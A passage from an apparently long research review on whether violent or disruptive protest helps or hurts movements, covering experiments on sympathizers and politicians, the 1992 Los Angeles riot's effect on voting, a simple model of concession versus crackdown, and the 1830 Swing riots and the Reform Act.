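When the flank group was violent and the main group peaceful, sympathizers' support for the flank group was more than two points lower than when both were peaceful. Among less sympathetic people, the difference was a little over one point. This complicates the claim that radical action mobilizes sympathizers, since their support for the radical group fell the most. Sympathizers did become about half a point more willing to support the moderates, while less sympathetic people's willingness did not change. If that increase is real, radical action can mobilize sympathizers to support the moderates instead of the radical group.

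The pattern arises partly because people with low sympathy gave even a peaceful group only about 2.5 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little support to withdraw. Sympathizers still rated the violent group higher than less sympathetic people did.

Sympathizers clearly cared more than other people about whether a group was violent. The evidence that moderates benefit more among sympathizers is weaker. Moderates gained half a point among sympathizers and did not gain among other people, but this difference was not statistically significant. Kane's estimate pointed in the same direction and was not significant either.

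After the Barcelona riots, support for 15M fell least among people who had voted for parties close to it, which seems to contradict the finding that sympathizers react most strongly. But those voters had been attached to a real movement for several years, while Dasch's participants had just learned about two fictional groups. People who are loyal to an organization may keep supporting it after radical protest when people who only share its goal would not.

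### Does violence make the cause seem more urgent?

All of Dasch's participants read about some kind of protest, so the experiments cannot show whether reading about a violent group makes sympathizers more willing to act than reading about no protest. *When will collective action be effective?* (Thomas and Louis, 2013) included that comparison in the first of its two experiments, which had 158 participants. The details come from *Study on protesting finds non-violence better communicates the illegitimacy of a situation* (Dolan, 2014), a report for the psychology news site PsyPost.

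Australians read about opponents of fracking who either collected signatures and raised awareness, or formed a blockade and threw projectiles. Those who read about the peaceful campaign were more likely to think fracking was wrong and more confident that the group could achieve something. Both beliefs were associated with greater support for future peaceful action. Those who read about the violent protest saw fracking no differently from people who had not read about any protest.

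The second experiment, with 139 participants, was about whaling. The activists either wrote letters, gathered petitions and demonstrated peacefully, or disabled whaling ships by ramming them and firing projectiles. Thomas and Louis also varied whether the article reported allegations of corruption at the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling. Wealthy pro-whaling countries had allegedly used foreign aid to buy poorer countries' votes.

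When readers learned of the alleged bribery, the peaceful protest made them more willing to endorse extreme action, but the violent protest did not. This is likely because writing to a commission that takes bribes looks futile. On this evidence, sympathizers become more open to radical tactics when they stop believing that ordinary ones can work, and seeing radicals in action does little to persuade them.

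However, the effect was indirect. It depended on readers' judgments of legitimacy and efficacy, which the researchers measured but could not randomly assign. Endorsing extreme action by others is also very different from boarding a ship oneself. The paper's title calls the participants sympathizers, but they were probably not committed activists, since Thomas described protest to PsyPost as an attempt to persuade "a bystander public".

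### Marching, blocking, looting and burning

Sympathizers' reactions to thrown projectiles and injured guards are a poor guide to how they react to milder disruption. *By Any Means Necessary?* (McLaren and Walker, 2024) compared reactions to four kinds of protest in a December 2022 online survey of 3,004 American adults, about half of them Black and half white. Four-fifths of the sample were assigned to read an invented report that a white police officer in St. Louis had killed an unarmed Black man and that people had marched in response. In one version the protesters only marched. In the other three they also blocked a highway exit, looted the convenience store where the shooting happened, or set fire to police headquarters. The protesters injured nobody in any version. A control group read about climate change instead.

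Blocking the exit does not seem to have hurt opinion of the protesters. Black and white respondents both thought it was as justified and reasonable as marching. But property damage did hurt opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black respondents' pride in the protesters was about 0.6 after a march or blockade and about 0.4 after looting or arson. Their shame and embarrassment rose by about 10 percentage points. White respondents reacted more strongly, with about 20 points more shame and nearly 30 points more embarrassment after looting than after a march.

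Looting generally drew a worse reaction than burning the police building, even though arson is not a milder act. McLaren and Walker suggest that people distinguished between an action aimed only at the police and one that involved a shop. Sympathizers may forgive considerable disruption if it targets the institution they are angry with.

McLaren and Walker treated Black respondents, and white respondents with low racial resentment (a survey measure of hostile attitudes toward Black Americans), as the people most likely to sympathize with Black Lives Matter, rather than selecting existing supporters. White respondents with low resentment approved of looting and arson much less than of marching. Those with high resentment already disliked the march so much that arson made little difference. The same pattern appeared in Dasch's experiment, and it may arise partly because approval that starts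 low has little room to fall.

The respondents also rated how effective they thought Black Lives Matter would be at advancing racial equality. Black respondents gave similar answers whichever article they had read, including the one about climate change. Reading about looting embarrassed them but did not make them doubt the movement, and reading about disruption did not make them more confident in it. White respondents became slightly more confident after reading about any of the protests, by at most 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. The peaceful march also had this effect, so the increase is not good evidence for radical tactics in particular.

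The loss of pride does not necessarily mean that people had turned against the protesters. McLaren and Walker suggest that Black respondents and sympathetic white respondents may have feared a backlash from white conservatives. People with that fear might keep their distance, or they might work harder to repair the damage. The survey had no questions about whether respondents planned to join, donate or vote.

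### Votes and registrations after the Los Angeles riot

Evidence on what people did is scarcer. Much of it comes from *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019), a study of the aftermath of the 1992 Los Angeles riot. The riot began on April 29, after a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. California held a primary election about a month after the riot ended.

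Voters in that primary decided whether the state should borrow $1.9 billion for public schools (Proposition 152) and $900 million for higher education (Proposition 153). They had voted on similar measures in June 1990, with $800 million for schools (Proposition 123) and $450 million for higher education (Proposition 121). Enos and colleagues reasoned that the riot might affect votes on public schools, because people associated school spending with the needs of poor Black neighborhoods. They did not expect it to affect votes on universities. They therefore subtracted the change in support for universities from the change in support for schools, which removes any general shift in voters' willingness to spend on education.

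| Bond measure | June 1990 | June 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools, Los Angeles County | 60.3% | 57.7% | −2.6 |
| Higher education, Los Angeles County | 59.7% | 56.8% | −2.9 |
| Public schools, all California | 57.5% | 52.9% | −4.6 |
| Higher education, all California | 55.0% | 50.8% | −4.2 |

Schools had a relative gain of 0.3 percentage points in the county as a whole (−2.6 minus −2.9) and a relative loss of 0.4 points in the state, both small changes. But in the Los Angeles basin, the area within about 30 kilometers of where the riot began, the relative gain was 4.9 points. Enos and colleagues estimated it at 7.3 points among African American voters and 2.8 points among white voters. Ballots are secret, so they had to infer these two figures from the racial makeup of each precinct.

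#### Was it the riot?

Nobody timed the riot around the election, which helps rule out some other explanations. Enos, Kaufman and Sands acknowledge in their *Online Appendix* that the method also requires the two elections and the paired questions to be similar enough to compare. They checked that their results did not depend on which other races were competitive.

The shift toward schools was larger in precincts closer to the intersection where the riot started. Distance from Black neighborhoods outside the riot area predicted the shift less well. There was no such shift in San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties, where people had seen the beating and heard the verdict on the news but had no comparable riot nearby.

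These checks make it likely that something local happened, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the riot from that of the anger that caused it. People in south central Los Angeles had more experience of the city's police than television viewers in San Diego, so the acquittal may have affected them more. Enos and colleagues describe the riot as a combination of influences, including the reaction to the verdict, the news coverage and whatever politicians did afterward. An activist who wants to know whether breaking windows mobilizes people would need to separate the effect of the violence from these other influences.

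#### Who registered to vote

In the basin, 5,579 people registered to vote in the five weekdays before the riot, and 24,587 registered in the five weekdays after it. The later group was 26% African American, up from 14%, and lived on average about two kilometers closer to where the riot began. New voters of both races were more likely to register as Democrats.

Some of these people would have registered to vote anyway, but the riot kept them from doing so just before the May 4 deadline, which officials extended by four days. To judge how much this mattered, Enos and colleagues compared 1992 with the 2004 presidential primary. Of those who registered in the last four weeks, 45% did so in the final five weekdays in 1992, compared with 31% in 2004. A deadline rush therefore explains part of the surge but probably not all of it.

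Another survey was under way in Los Angeles County when the riot broke out. Among its 426 Black respondents, support for education spending was no different afterward. The most likely explanation for the vote is therefore that more people who already favored school spending registered, turned out or answered the school question, which is mobilization in the strict sense. The survey could not show whether the same was true of white voters, because it included only 185 of them and those interviewed before and after the riot were too different to compare.

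People did not need to approve of the riot to register to vote after it. In a national poll taken during the riot, only 35% of African Americans said that anger over the verdict justified the violence. The new voters also stayed involved. Enos and colleagues searched California's 2005 voter file and found about half of the people who had registered just before or after the riot. Among those they found, 87% of the Black Democrats who had registered after the riot were still Democrats, and people who had registered after it were about as likely to vote in 2004 as those who had registered before it.

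McLaren and Walker see their findings as contradicting these, because greater disruption did not improve Black respondents' view of Black Lives Matter. They suggest that their photographs, which hid the protesters' race, may have weakened any sense of shared identity. But the results may not conflict. Black Angelenos' opinions did not change after the riot either, but the number who registered did, and McLaren and Walker did not measure registration.

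#### Voting and going back to the streets

Sympathizers who become more likely to vote may still become less likely to protest. Shuman and colleagues describe a study that used machine learning to detect violence in photographs tweeted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. When protesters were more violent, fewer people came to later protests. The study is correlational, and police often respond to violent protests with force, so some people may have stayed away because they feared the police.

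The people in those crowds were already active, whereas many of the new registrants in Los Angeles had not been on the voter rolls. Voting is also more private and safer than marching beside people throwing stones. Violence could therefore shrink a movement's crowds while bringing new supporters to the polls, at least where the grievance is as widely felt as it was in Los Angeles and an election is only weeks away.

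## How do politicians and officials respond when tested in experiments?

New voters help a movement because politicians want their votes. Researchers have also tested politicians' reactions more directly, by describing an invented protest or showing an invented news report about one, then asking what they would do. These experiments mostly measure early responses, such as whether a politician would listen, hold a meeting or raise the issue with colleagues, and cannot show whether the politician would go on to change a rule.

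### Disapproval and responsiveness together

*Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* (Druckman, Manekin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether different audiences respond differently to protest. It reports parallel experiments in the United States on ordinary citizens, people affiliated with civic organizations, and public officials. All three groups saw scenarios about protests over public policy, which varied in whether the protesters were Black or white and whether they used violent, disruptive tactics.

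Violent protests drew disapproval, but they also produced policy responsiveness, whatever the protesters' race. Race did matter when the protests were nonviolent:

| Protest | Approval | Policy responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, white protesters | Higher | No |
| Nonviolent, Black protesters | Lower | Yes |
| Violent, either race | Disapproval | Yes |

The abstract by Druckman and colleagues gives one overall result for the three groups, so it does not show that officials gave way while citizens disapproved. The same people could have both disapproved and been responsive. A citizen can dislike a riot and still want the government to deal with its cause, as conservatives in liberal areas of the United States may have done in 2020. Citizens cannot grant concessions, so responsiveness presumably means something weaker for them than for officials, such as wanting a policy to change.

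Even so, approval was a poor guide to responsiveness. The protesters who behaved best and were liked best got nothing for it.

Peaceful marches by white protesters were the only kind of protest in the experiments that got no response. An argument by the political scientist LaGina Gause, which Leuschner (2024) describes in *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, could explain why. Members of minorities tend to have fewer resources and face a higher risk of repressive policing, so when they protest anyway, a politician can infer that the issue matters a great deal to them. Gause found that members of the United States Congress responded to civil rights protests in their roll-call votes between 1991 and 1997, and that the response came mostly from female representatives and from Democrats who already agreed with the protesters. People who take part in violent protest also risk injury and prison. White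 protesters who march peacefully would then face the least hardship and risk of all the protesters in the experiments.

Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests another explanation. In *Effective for Whom?* (2022), Manekin and Mitts argue that people stereotype ethnic minorities as violent and so see their protests as more violent than they are. If violence produces both disapproval and responsiveness, a peaceful protest mistaken for a slightly violent one should produce some of each, which would explain why Black nonviolent protesters got both.

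However, Manekin and Mitts concluded that this misperception hurts minorities, because it increases support for repressing them and makes their campaigns less likely to succeed. That is hard to reconcile with Black protesters being the only nonviolent protesters to get a response. Both findings may be true if officials who look into a grievance after one march would still support a police crackdown on a long campaign.

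### Squatters in a Belgian town

The disruption was much milder in an experiment by Leuschner (2024), *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*. In spring 2023, 1,003 Dutch-speaking local politicians in Flanders and Brussels took part. They were 64 mayors, 262 aldermen (members of a municipality's executive) and 677 councilors, with an average of 14 years of experience.

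Each politician read a short scenario about people in his or her own municipality protesting against a shortage of affordable housing. Leuschner varied three features of the protest, with two versions of each, which gives eight possible scenarios. There were either 10 or 500 protesters. They either chanted peacefully in the streets, or some of them squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbors. Their demand was either concrete (converting a vacant office space into affordable housing) or abstract (solving the housing crisis).

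The politicians then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to react in each of six ways. They could combine reactions, because a mayor might both meet protesters and send the police. Leuschner treated three of the reactions as responsive: listening to the demands, suggesting a meeting, and getting party colleagues to pay attention to housing. On an index of these three, peaceful protest scored about 0.25 points higher than squatting. The table shows each reaction separately.

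| Reaction | Average | Effect of chanting instead of squatting | Effect of 500 protesters instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 5.4 | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Suggest a meeting | 5.2 | +0.20 | No clear effect |
| Raise the issue in the party | 5.3 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Not react | 2.3 | No clear effect | −0.18 |
| Want police to secure the site | 3.8 | −0.96 | +0.44 |
| Want disruptive protesters arrested | 3.3 | −0.68 | +0.27 |

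Compared with chanting, squatting affected politicians' support for policing more than their willingness to talk. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for having police secure the site and about 0.3 for listening to the protesters. It was also large for arrests, but politicians were rating the arrest of protesters who cause a disturbance, and nobody in the chanting crowd was causing one.

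Politicians were still fairly responsive to squatters. Even a group of ten that made an abstract demand and included some squatters scored 5.1 on the responsiveness index, on the "likely" side of the scale. Squatting also did not make politicians more inclined to do nothing. If these answers are honest, mild disruption loses protesters a little goodwill and brings the police, but it seldom stops politicians from hearing them out.

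Leuschner had expected larger crowds and concrete demands to help as well. A crowd of 500 made politicians more likely to bring up housing within their party and less likely to ignore the protest, but no more willing to meet the protesters. She suggests they may have found it unrealistic to engage directly with such a large group. Concrete demands made no clear difference. If anything, politicians were slightly less likely to listen to protesters who made them, perhaps because they felt they already understood what the protesters wanted.

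### Politicians and their own voters

Leuschner attributes the advantage of peaceful protest to politicians' wish to be reelected. In her account, they respond to a protest when they expect that their own voters have joined it or will later. Peaceful protest should attract more of these voters because most people consider it legitimate and can join safely. Politicians can also more easily justify to party colleagues why they responded favorably if the protesters behaved well.

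To explore this, she asked the politicians to guess what percentage of the protesters voted for their party. The average guess was 33% for a peaceful protest and 25% for one with squatters, although the scenario gave no information about how anyone had voted.

The guesses also varied with the politicians' own views. The figures below are approximate and come from Leuschner's published regression results. They are for a protest of ten people with the abstract demand, as judged by politicians at the two ends of her left-right scale.

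| | Furthest left | Furthest right |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to listen to squatters (1–7) | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to listen to peaceful protesters (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Expected share of own voters among squatters | 37% | 14% |
| Expected share of own voters among peaceful protesters | 39% | 27% |

Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to squatters as to peaceful protesters chanting in the street, and they expected similar numbers of their own voters in both groups. Right-wing politicians preferred the peaceful protesters and expected more of their voters among them. Leuschner points out that people associate squatting with the left, so left-wing politicians may have seen the squatters as politically close to them. They still wanted more police at the squat than at a peaceful protest.

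These results fit the account, but they are weak evidence for it. The politicians guessed the protesters' votes after saying how they would react. A politician who had just promised to meet the chanting crowd might have justified the promise by deciding that its members were probably supporters. Leuschner's statistical analysis of this question also treats responsiveness as a cause of the guess, the reverse of her theory. She argues that the order makes little difference in practice, but it would matter to a campaign deciding what to do. Protesters can gain by making it obvious that they are constituents if politicians respond because they recognize their voters, but not if politicians only rationalize afterward.

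#### Schools in Sweden

Leuschner's Swedish experiment came closer to separating the effects of who the protesters are and what they want. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 1,124 local politicians read a description of 100 residents protesting peacefully over school budgets. The protesters were described as mostly men or mostly women, in their 20s or 60s, and from either a neighborhood where mostly Swedes lived or a segregated one where mostly people with a migration background lived. They demanded either more money for public schools and fewer independent schools, a left-wing position in Sweden, or more freedom of choice and more money for independent schools, a right-wing position.

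Having the same age, gender or migration background as the protesters had no clear effect on how politicians responded. The estimated effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 points on a five-point index, and chance could account for all of them. Sharing the protesters' policy preferences had a much larger estimated effect of 1.44 points.

Whether politicians agreed with the protesters mattered more for some actions than for others. Left-wing and right-wing politicians were both fairly willing to meet protesters they disagreed with. They were more selective, especially on the left, about raising the issue within their party or putting it on the municipal assembly's agenda. A movement that counts meetings as progress could therefore overestimate its influence, because politicians can grant meetings as what Lipsky calls symbolic rewards.

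Left-wing politicians were more responsive overall and also favored their own side more. Politicians from the Moderate Party, Sweden's main conservative party, responded least, even to protesters who shared their views on school choice. They seem to have objected to protest as a way of making demands. Before they read the scenario, they were already the most doubtful that protests are useful for local decision-making. And although the right-wing demand was less popular in general, Moderate politicians were the firmest supporters of for-profit schools, so they should have been the easiest to win over.

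All the protests in this experiment were peaceful, so it cannot show how much disruption politicians forgive in people they agree with. It also cannot distinguish politicians who respond to win votes from those who already want the same policy. The Belgian results have the same problem, since a left-wing councilor who listened to squatters may simply have cared about housing. Such a councilor is a sympathizer as well as a policymaker, so her reaction is weak evidence of how a neutral or hostile councilor would behave.

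#### Protests in a politician's own district

Some research on how politicians respond to protests outside experiments also fits the idea that they pay most attention to their own voters. Schürmann (2023), in *The impact of local protests on political elite communication*, studied members of the German parliament after the first global climate strike in March 2019. Members whose districts had more protests paid more attention to the strike movement and to environmental policy. The effect on attention to environmental policy was larger in parliamentary debates than on social media.

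*Location matters* (2024) found a similar pattern in politicians' Twitter posts about protests during the Covid-19 pandemic. Politicians responded most to protests in the area they represented, and those with seats at lower levels of the electoral system responded more to local protests than those at higher levels.

Voters are an obvious reason for this, but politicians also hear more about what happens near home. Both studies measured what politicians talked about, and politicians may mention a protest only to condemn it. The studies are therefore better evidence that local protest draws politicians' attention to an issue than that it persuades them.

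### Crowds and broken windows

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) tested politicians with more power than local ones. Its sample was 269 Belgian politicians in the national and regional parliaments and governments, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. This was 65% of everyone contacted, a high response rate for such busy people. In spring 2015, researchers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each one two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for a more humane asylum policy.

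The experiment tested an idea from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protests influence people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. For a politician, these answer practical questions about public opinion: whether the protesters are respectable citizens, whether they agree on what they want, how many of them there are, and whether they will keep going. Wouters and Walgrave varied each one:

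| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, scuffles and arrests | Calm and peaceful |
| Unity | Some demand a clearer asylum policy, others peace in Syria | Everyone makes the same demand |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, another planned for next week |

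After each report, the politicians answered questions on a 0-to-10 scale about how important they found the issue, how much they agreed with the demonstrators, and whether they might act on it. Acting meant taking a public stance or a formal step such as asking a question in parliament.

Politicians rated large and united demonstrations highest, and each of these features raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Commitment had little effect, though politicians were more likely to mention the protest to colleagues if they expected another one.

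Broken windows and scuffles lowered politicians' agreement with the demonstrators by about 0.4 points but had no significant effect on how important politicians found the issue or whether they intended to act. As in the American experiments, the effect on approval differed from the effect on responsiveness, although here violence gained the protesters nothing. Violence may still have reduced intended action. The best estimate is a loss of about 0.1 points, but it could be as large as 0.3, which is close to what protesters gained from unity.

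All these effects were small compared with the effect of politicians' existing beliefs. Wouters and Walgrave estimated that politicians' intention to act would score 5.3 after a demonstration with all four strengths and 4.2 after one with none. The estimate was 9.5 for a left-wing, French-speaking politician who specialized in asylum and fully supported asylum seekers, and 2.2 for one who was the opposite in every respect. A movement would gain far more from getting a sympathetic person into office, or onto the right committee, than from improving its demonstrations.

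### Why the results differ

Taken at face value, the results for disruption are mixed. Violence increased responsiveness in the American experiments, broken windows made no clear difference to Belgian legislators' intention to act, and squatting made Belgian local politicians slightly less responsive.

One explanation is that the tactics differed in severity. Shuman and colleagues argue that disruption works on resistant people by making a protest hard to ignore. People who don't live nearby can easily ignore a few squatters in an empty house, so the squatters may have been irritating enough to lose goodwill without creating pressure to settle. If so, responsiveness might rise again as disruption gets worse. But the experiments also differ in country, issue, type of politician and questions asked, so they cannot establish such a pattern.

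The studies may also compare disruption with different things. Neither Belgian experiment included politicians who saw no protest, so both show only whether one kind of protest does better than another. When Druckman and colleagues write that white nonviolent protesters did not generate responsiveness, they probably mean that these protesters did no better than no protest at all. If so, the American and Belgian results are compatible, since squatting could still do better than no protest.

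Some of the differences between the two Belgian experiments are smaller than they look. Wouters and Walgrave found that size mattered, while Leuschner found no clear overall effect, but her large protest had 500 people, the same number as their small one. In her experiment, larger protests did make politicians more likely to say they would raise the issue within their party, which is similar to the actions Wouters and Walgrave asked about. National politicians can ask a question in parliament about a protest of 5,000 people without meeting any of the protesters.

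The two experiments' results differ more clearly on ideology. Wouters and Walgrave ran 48 tests of whether a politician's party, region, specialization or prior views changed the effect of any feature of the demonstration, and none was statistically significant. Left-wing politicians started out more favorable to asylum protesters but were no more forgiving of broken windows. In Leuschner's experiment, left-wing politicians seemed more forgiving of squatters. This may be because squatting is clearly associated with the left and clearly connected to housing, whereas smashing a shop window has no obvious connection to asylum policy. The difference could also be due to sample size, because an experiment with 269 politicians can easily miss a modest difference between left and right.

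#### What politicians will admit in a survey

Politicians also have reasons to give answers that look good. Most know that voters expect them to listen, which may be why almost every protest in Leuschner's experiment scored above 5 out of 7. They also know they are not supposed to reward people for breaking the law, so a mayor who would quietly offer squatters a deal to leave might not admit it to a researcher, even anonymously.

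Leuschner tried to reduce this problem. She described only a fraction of the protesters as squatting and let politicians rate several reactions instead of choosing between responding and refusing. She acknowledges that some bias probably remains. This bias would make disruption look less effective than it is and could explain part of peaceful protest's 0.25-point advantage.

The same bias makes the American finding more interesting, at least if the officials contributed to it, because people who want to look principled should be reluctant to admit that violence moves them. But how reluctant they are depends on the question, since an official can say that she would look into the protesters' grievance without seeming to give in to them.

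A written scenario or a one-minute news report also puts no real pressure on politicians. No road is blocked, no business owner calls to complain, and they don't have to wonder what the protesters will do next week. If disruption works mainly through such pressure, these experiments will underestimate its effect. The Belgian news report that mentioned another demonstration the following week made only a weak threat of escalation, and it barely affected politicians' willingness to act. Past concessions made under the threat of real disruption are a better test.

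#### Radicals inside the same crowd

In both Belgian experiments, the disruptive people were a minority within a larger protest. Some of the housing protesters squatted, and police arrested "a group of troublemakers" at the end of the asylum march. The politicians then gave their reactions to the protesters as a whole.

As in the Barcelona survey, politicians in the Belgian experiments could not rate the moderates separately. A politician who was less willing to meet a crowd that included squatters might have been more willing to meet a housing charity with no ties to the squatters. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a radical flank helps moderates get a meeting, which is often what activists hope for when they defend radicals.

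### Officials who do not face voters

If politicians respond to people they take for their own voters, the results may not apply to unelected officials. In *Responding to whom?*, Rasmussen and Otjes (2024) report an experiment on more than 2,000 local, regional and national representatives in Denmark and the Netherlands. Public opinion had a strong direct effect on how the politicians intended to vote, while the positions of interest groups had weaker effects.

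Regulators who write testing standards for AI models, scientists on advisory committees, and heads of AI companies do not run for reelection. A regulator may care more about what the minister thinks, whether a rule would survive a court challenge, and what other specialists would say about it. An advisory scientist is unlikely to ask how many protesters support his party, but he may worry that colleagues will think less of him if he appears to side with radical protesters.

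Large numbers of protesters, which impressed Belgian legislators, may therefore influence these people less. Unity might still help, since an official who has to draft a rule needs to know what the protesters want. These are guesses, because the Belgian, Swedish, Danish and Dutch experiments all tested elected representatives. The "public officials" in the American experiments could include appointed ones, but the combined result does not show how they reacted.

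The effect of protest may also depend on the issue. Wouters and Walgrave used asylum, on which Belgian politicians already had firm opinions, and they expect protest to have more influence on newer issues. Many legislators have thought about AI for only a few years and have no long-standing party position to defend, so a protest could move them more than it moved the Belgians, either toward the protesters' position or away from it.

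## When does fear of escalation lead those in power to concede?

The experiments on politicians barely tested the effect of an escalation threat. An official who fears worse trouble later can give way without liking the protesters or agreeing with them, because she only has to think that a concession will harm her less than the trouble it prevents.

### What a concession has to buy

In the earlier example, protesters have occupied the mayor's office to demand a rule on broken heating. Let p0 be the chance that the protest escalates and causes damage if the mayor makes no deal, and p1 the chance that it does so even with a deal. Let d be the damage from escalation and c the cost of the heating rule. Let r be the harm from seeming to reward disruption, such as encouraging other groups to occupy the office or losing the votes of residents who wanted a firm response.

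Doing nothing has an expected cost of p0 × d. Conceding has an expected cost of p1 × d, plus c and r. Conceding is therefore cheaper when

(p0 − p1)d > c + r

Suppose p0 = 0.3, p1 = 0.1, d = 100 and c = 12 (all invented numbers). A deal then prevents 20 units of expected damage. If r = 5, the deal costs 17 and the mayor should make it. If r = 15, it costs 27 and the mayor should put up with the occupation.

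The left side depends on the difference between p0 and p1, so fear of escalation gives the mayor a reason to concede only if conceding would make escalation less likely. If the protesters will escalate whatever happens, p1 equals p0 and a concession does not reduce the risk. Radicals who announce that they will never be satisfied may therefore frighten the mayor more but be less likely to win a concession.

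Moderates can help by lowering r. The mayor might lose 15 by visibly giving in to the occupiers but only 5 by signing an agreement with the old tenants' association. The association then gets a deal that neither group could have got alone. This is a positive radical flank effect, and it doesn't require anyone to like the association more than before.

But the association cannot call off the occupiers. If a deal with it lowers the chance of escalation only to 0.2, the mayor gives up 17 units to prevent 10 units of damage. The deal has to satisfy enough of the radicals, or of the people who might join them, to lower that chance further.

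Protesters also have to believe that the concession will last. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) summarizes a theory of democratization that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built on this problem. In this theory, mass unrest is hard to organize and soon fades, so people expect rulers to break their promises once it ends. The right to vote is harder to take back, so extending it calms people more than promising lower taxes. The same reasoning suggests that officials under pressure should sometimes choose a binding rule, because a vague commitment may not end the protests.

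### Repression as a third option

The mayor can also send in the police. Let p2 be the chance of escalation after a crackdown and k the cost of the crackdown itself, including police time, court cases and bad publicity. The total expected cost is then p2 × d + k. The table adds two invented crackdowns, each with k = 10. In one, p2 is 0.15 because most protesters give up. In the other, p2 is 0.4 because the arrests bring more people onto the streets.

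| Option | Expected damage | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Concede, r = 5 | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| Concede, r = 15 | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Crack down, most people give up | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Crack down, more people join | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A mayor who expects people to give up will crack down, even when r is only 5 and conceding would be better than doing nothing. So a threat can be serious enough to make officials act without making them concede.

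Higher stakes can lead the mayor to concede. If d doubles to 200, the expected loss is 40 from a successful crackdown and 37 from a concession with r = 5, because the concession leaves a smaller chance of the worst outcome. But more violent protesters are also likely to raise r, since giving in to arson looks worse than giving in to a sit-in. At r = 15, the expected loss from conceding rises to 47, and the mayor again prefers a crackdown.

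Officials can also arrest the radicals while making a deal with the moderates. Activists may find this outcome the hardest to evaluate, because the people who created the pressure go to prison while others benefit from the deal.

All these quantities are decision makers' beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who picks the values after the fact can explain any concession or refusal. A real test has to compare decision makers who faced different levels of threat but were otherwise alike.

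### Who gave money to civil rights moderates?

Haines's figures on outside donations to civil rights organizations cover 1952 to 1970. The money came from individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, government, and other groups, such as social and fraternal organizations. He reasoned that if radicals helped moderates, the moderates' outside income should have risen.

He ranked seven organizations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). According to Morgan, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and the income of the movement as a whole rose sharply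 during the 1960s. But after 1965, income generally fell for CORE and SNCC, the two most radical groups.

The Ford Foundation's grants followed a similar pattern. In the late 1960s the foundation preferred established organizations that worked on education and the law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and its largest grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP.

The split after 1965, during years of large urban riots, is consistent with donors being alarmed by radicals and wanting to strengthen people they could work with. But the moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC and nine years before the Black Panther Party was founded. Many donors may simply have come to admire the movement. SNCC and CORE also embraced Black Power in 1966, and some donors could have stopped giving because they disliked that change, not because they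 were afraid.

The figures are weak. Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the outside income. Morgan also found it unclear how Haines chose the seven organizations. Haines's argument relies on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but neither is among the groups whose income he analyzed.

Donating is also much easier than conceding. A foundation that funds the Urban League meant to give the money away anyway, so c is close to zero, and few people would accuse the foundation of rewarding disruption. Haines's data are therefore better evidence of which groups outsiders preferred to strengthen than of when a government concedes.

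### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Aidt and Franck tested whether fear of revolution helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the right to vote. They compared voters in rural England who lived near the riots of 1830 with voters who lived farther away.

Before the act, at most 3% of the English population could vote. The Whigs, one of the two main parties, wanted to extend the vote to more property owners and give seats to the growing industrial cities. The leaders of the other party, the Tories, opposed any reform. A general election in the summer of 1830 led to a Whig government, and another in the spring of 1831 was effectively a referendum on its reform bill.

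Most of the Swing riots happened between these two elections. Landless farm laborers burned haystacks and farmhouses, smashed threshing machines, and extorted money and food from farmers and clergymen. The riots took their name from Captain Swing, a mythical avenger whose signature appeared on threatening letters. The laborers were mainly angry about low wages and unemployment, and historians have found little sign that they were campaigning for parliamentary reform. This helps the test because the riots are less likely to have broken out in places already turning toward the Whigs.

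Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and the highest count was 71. They compared this count with the share of seats that reformers (the Whigs and a few Radicals) won in 1831, adjusting for earlier support for the Whigs, corruption, local occupations and other characteristics.

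Reformers won 42.9% of seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimated the riots' contribution in three ways:

| Method | Estimated effect on reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Comparing all constituencies, with statistical controls | +0.47 points for each nearby riot |
| Matching constituencies that had more than one nearby riot with similar ones that had one or none | About +14 points |
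| Using distance from the village where the riots began | +2.5 points for each nearby riot |

The last method uses the way the riots spread. They began in Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, and moved outward along the roads, so places a short journey away had more riots. Aidt and Franck used only the differences in rioting that this travel time could predict. The result is trustworthy if travel time from Sevenoaks affected the vote only through the riots. That is a strong assumption because places near Sevenoaks are also close to London, although Aidt and Franck adjusted for each constituency's connections to the capital.

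By every method, the estimates show that riots helped reformers get elected, but the size of the effect varies. On the lowest estimate, the share of reformers elected was about 5 percentage points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest. The highest estimate is 28 points. Aidt and Franck write that, on the lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. Their figures suggest somewhat less, since they calculate that the riots raised the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, or 5.2 of the 13.7 points gained.

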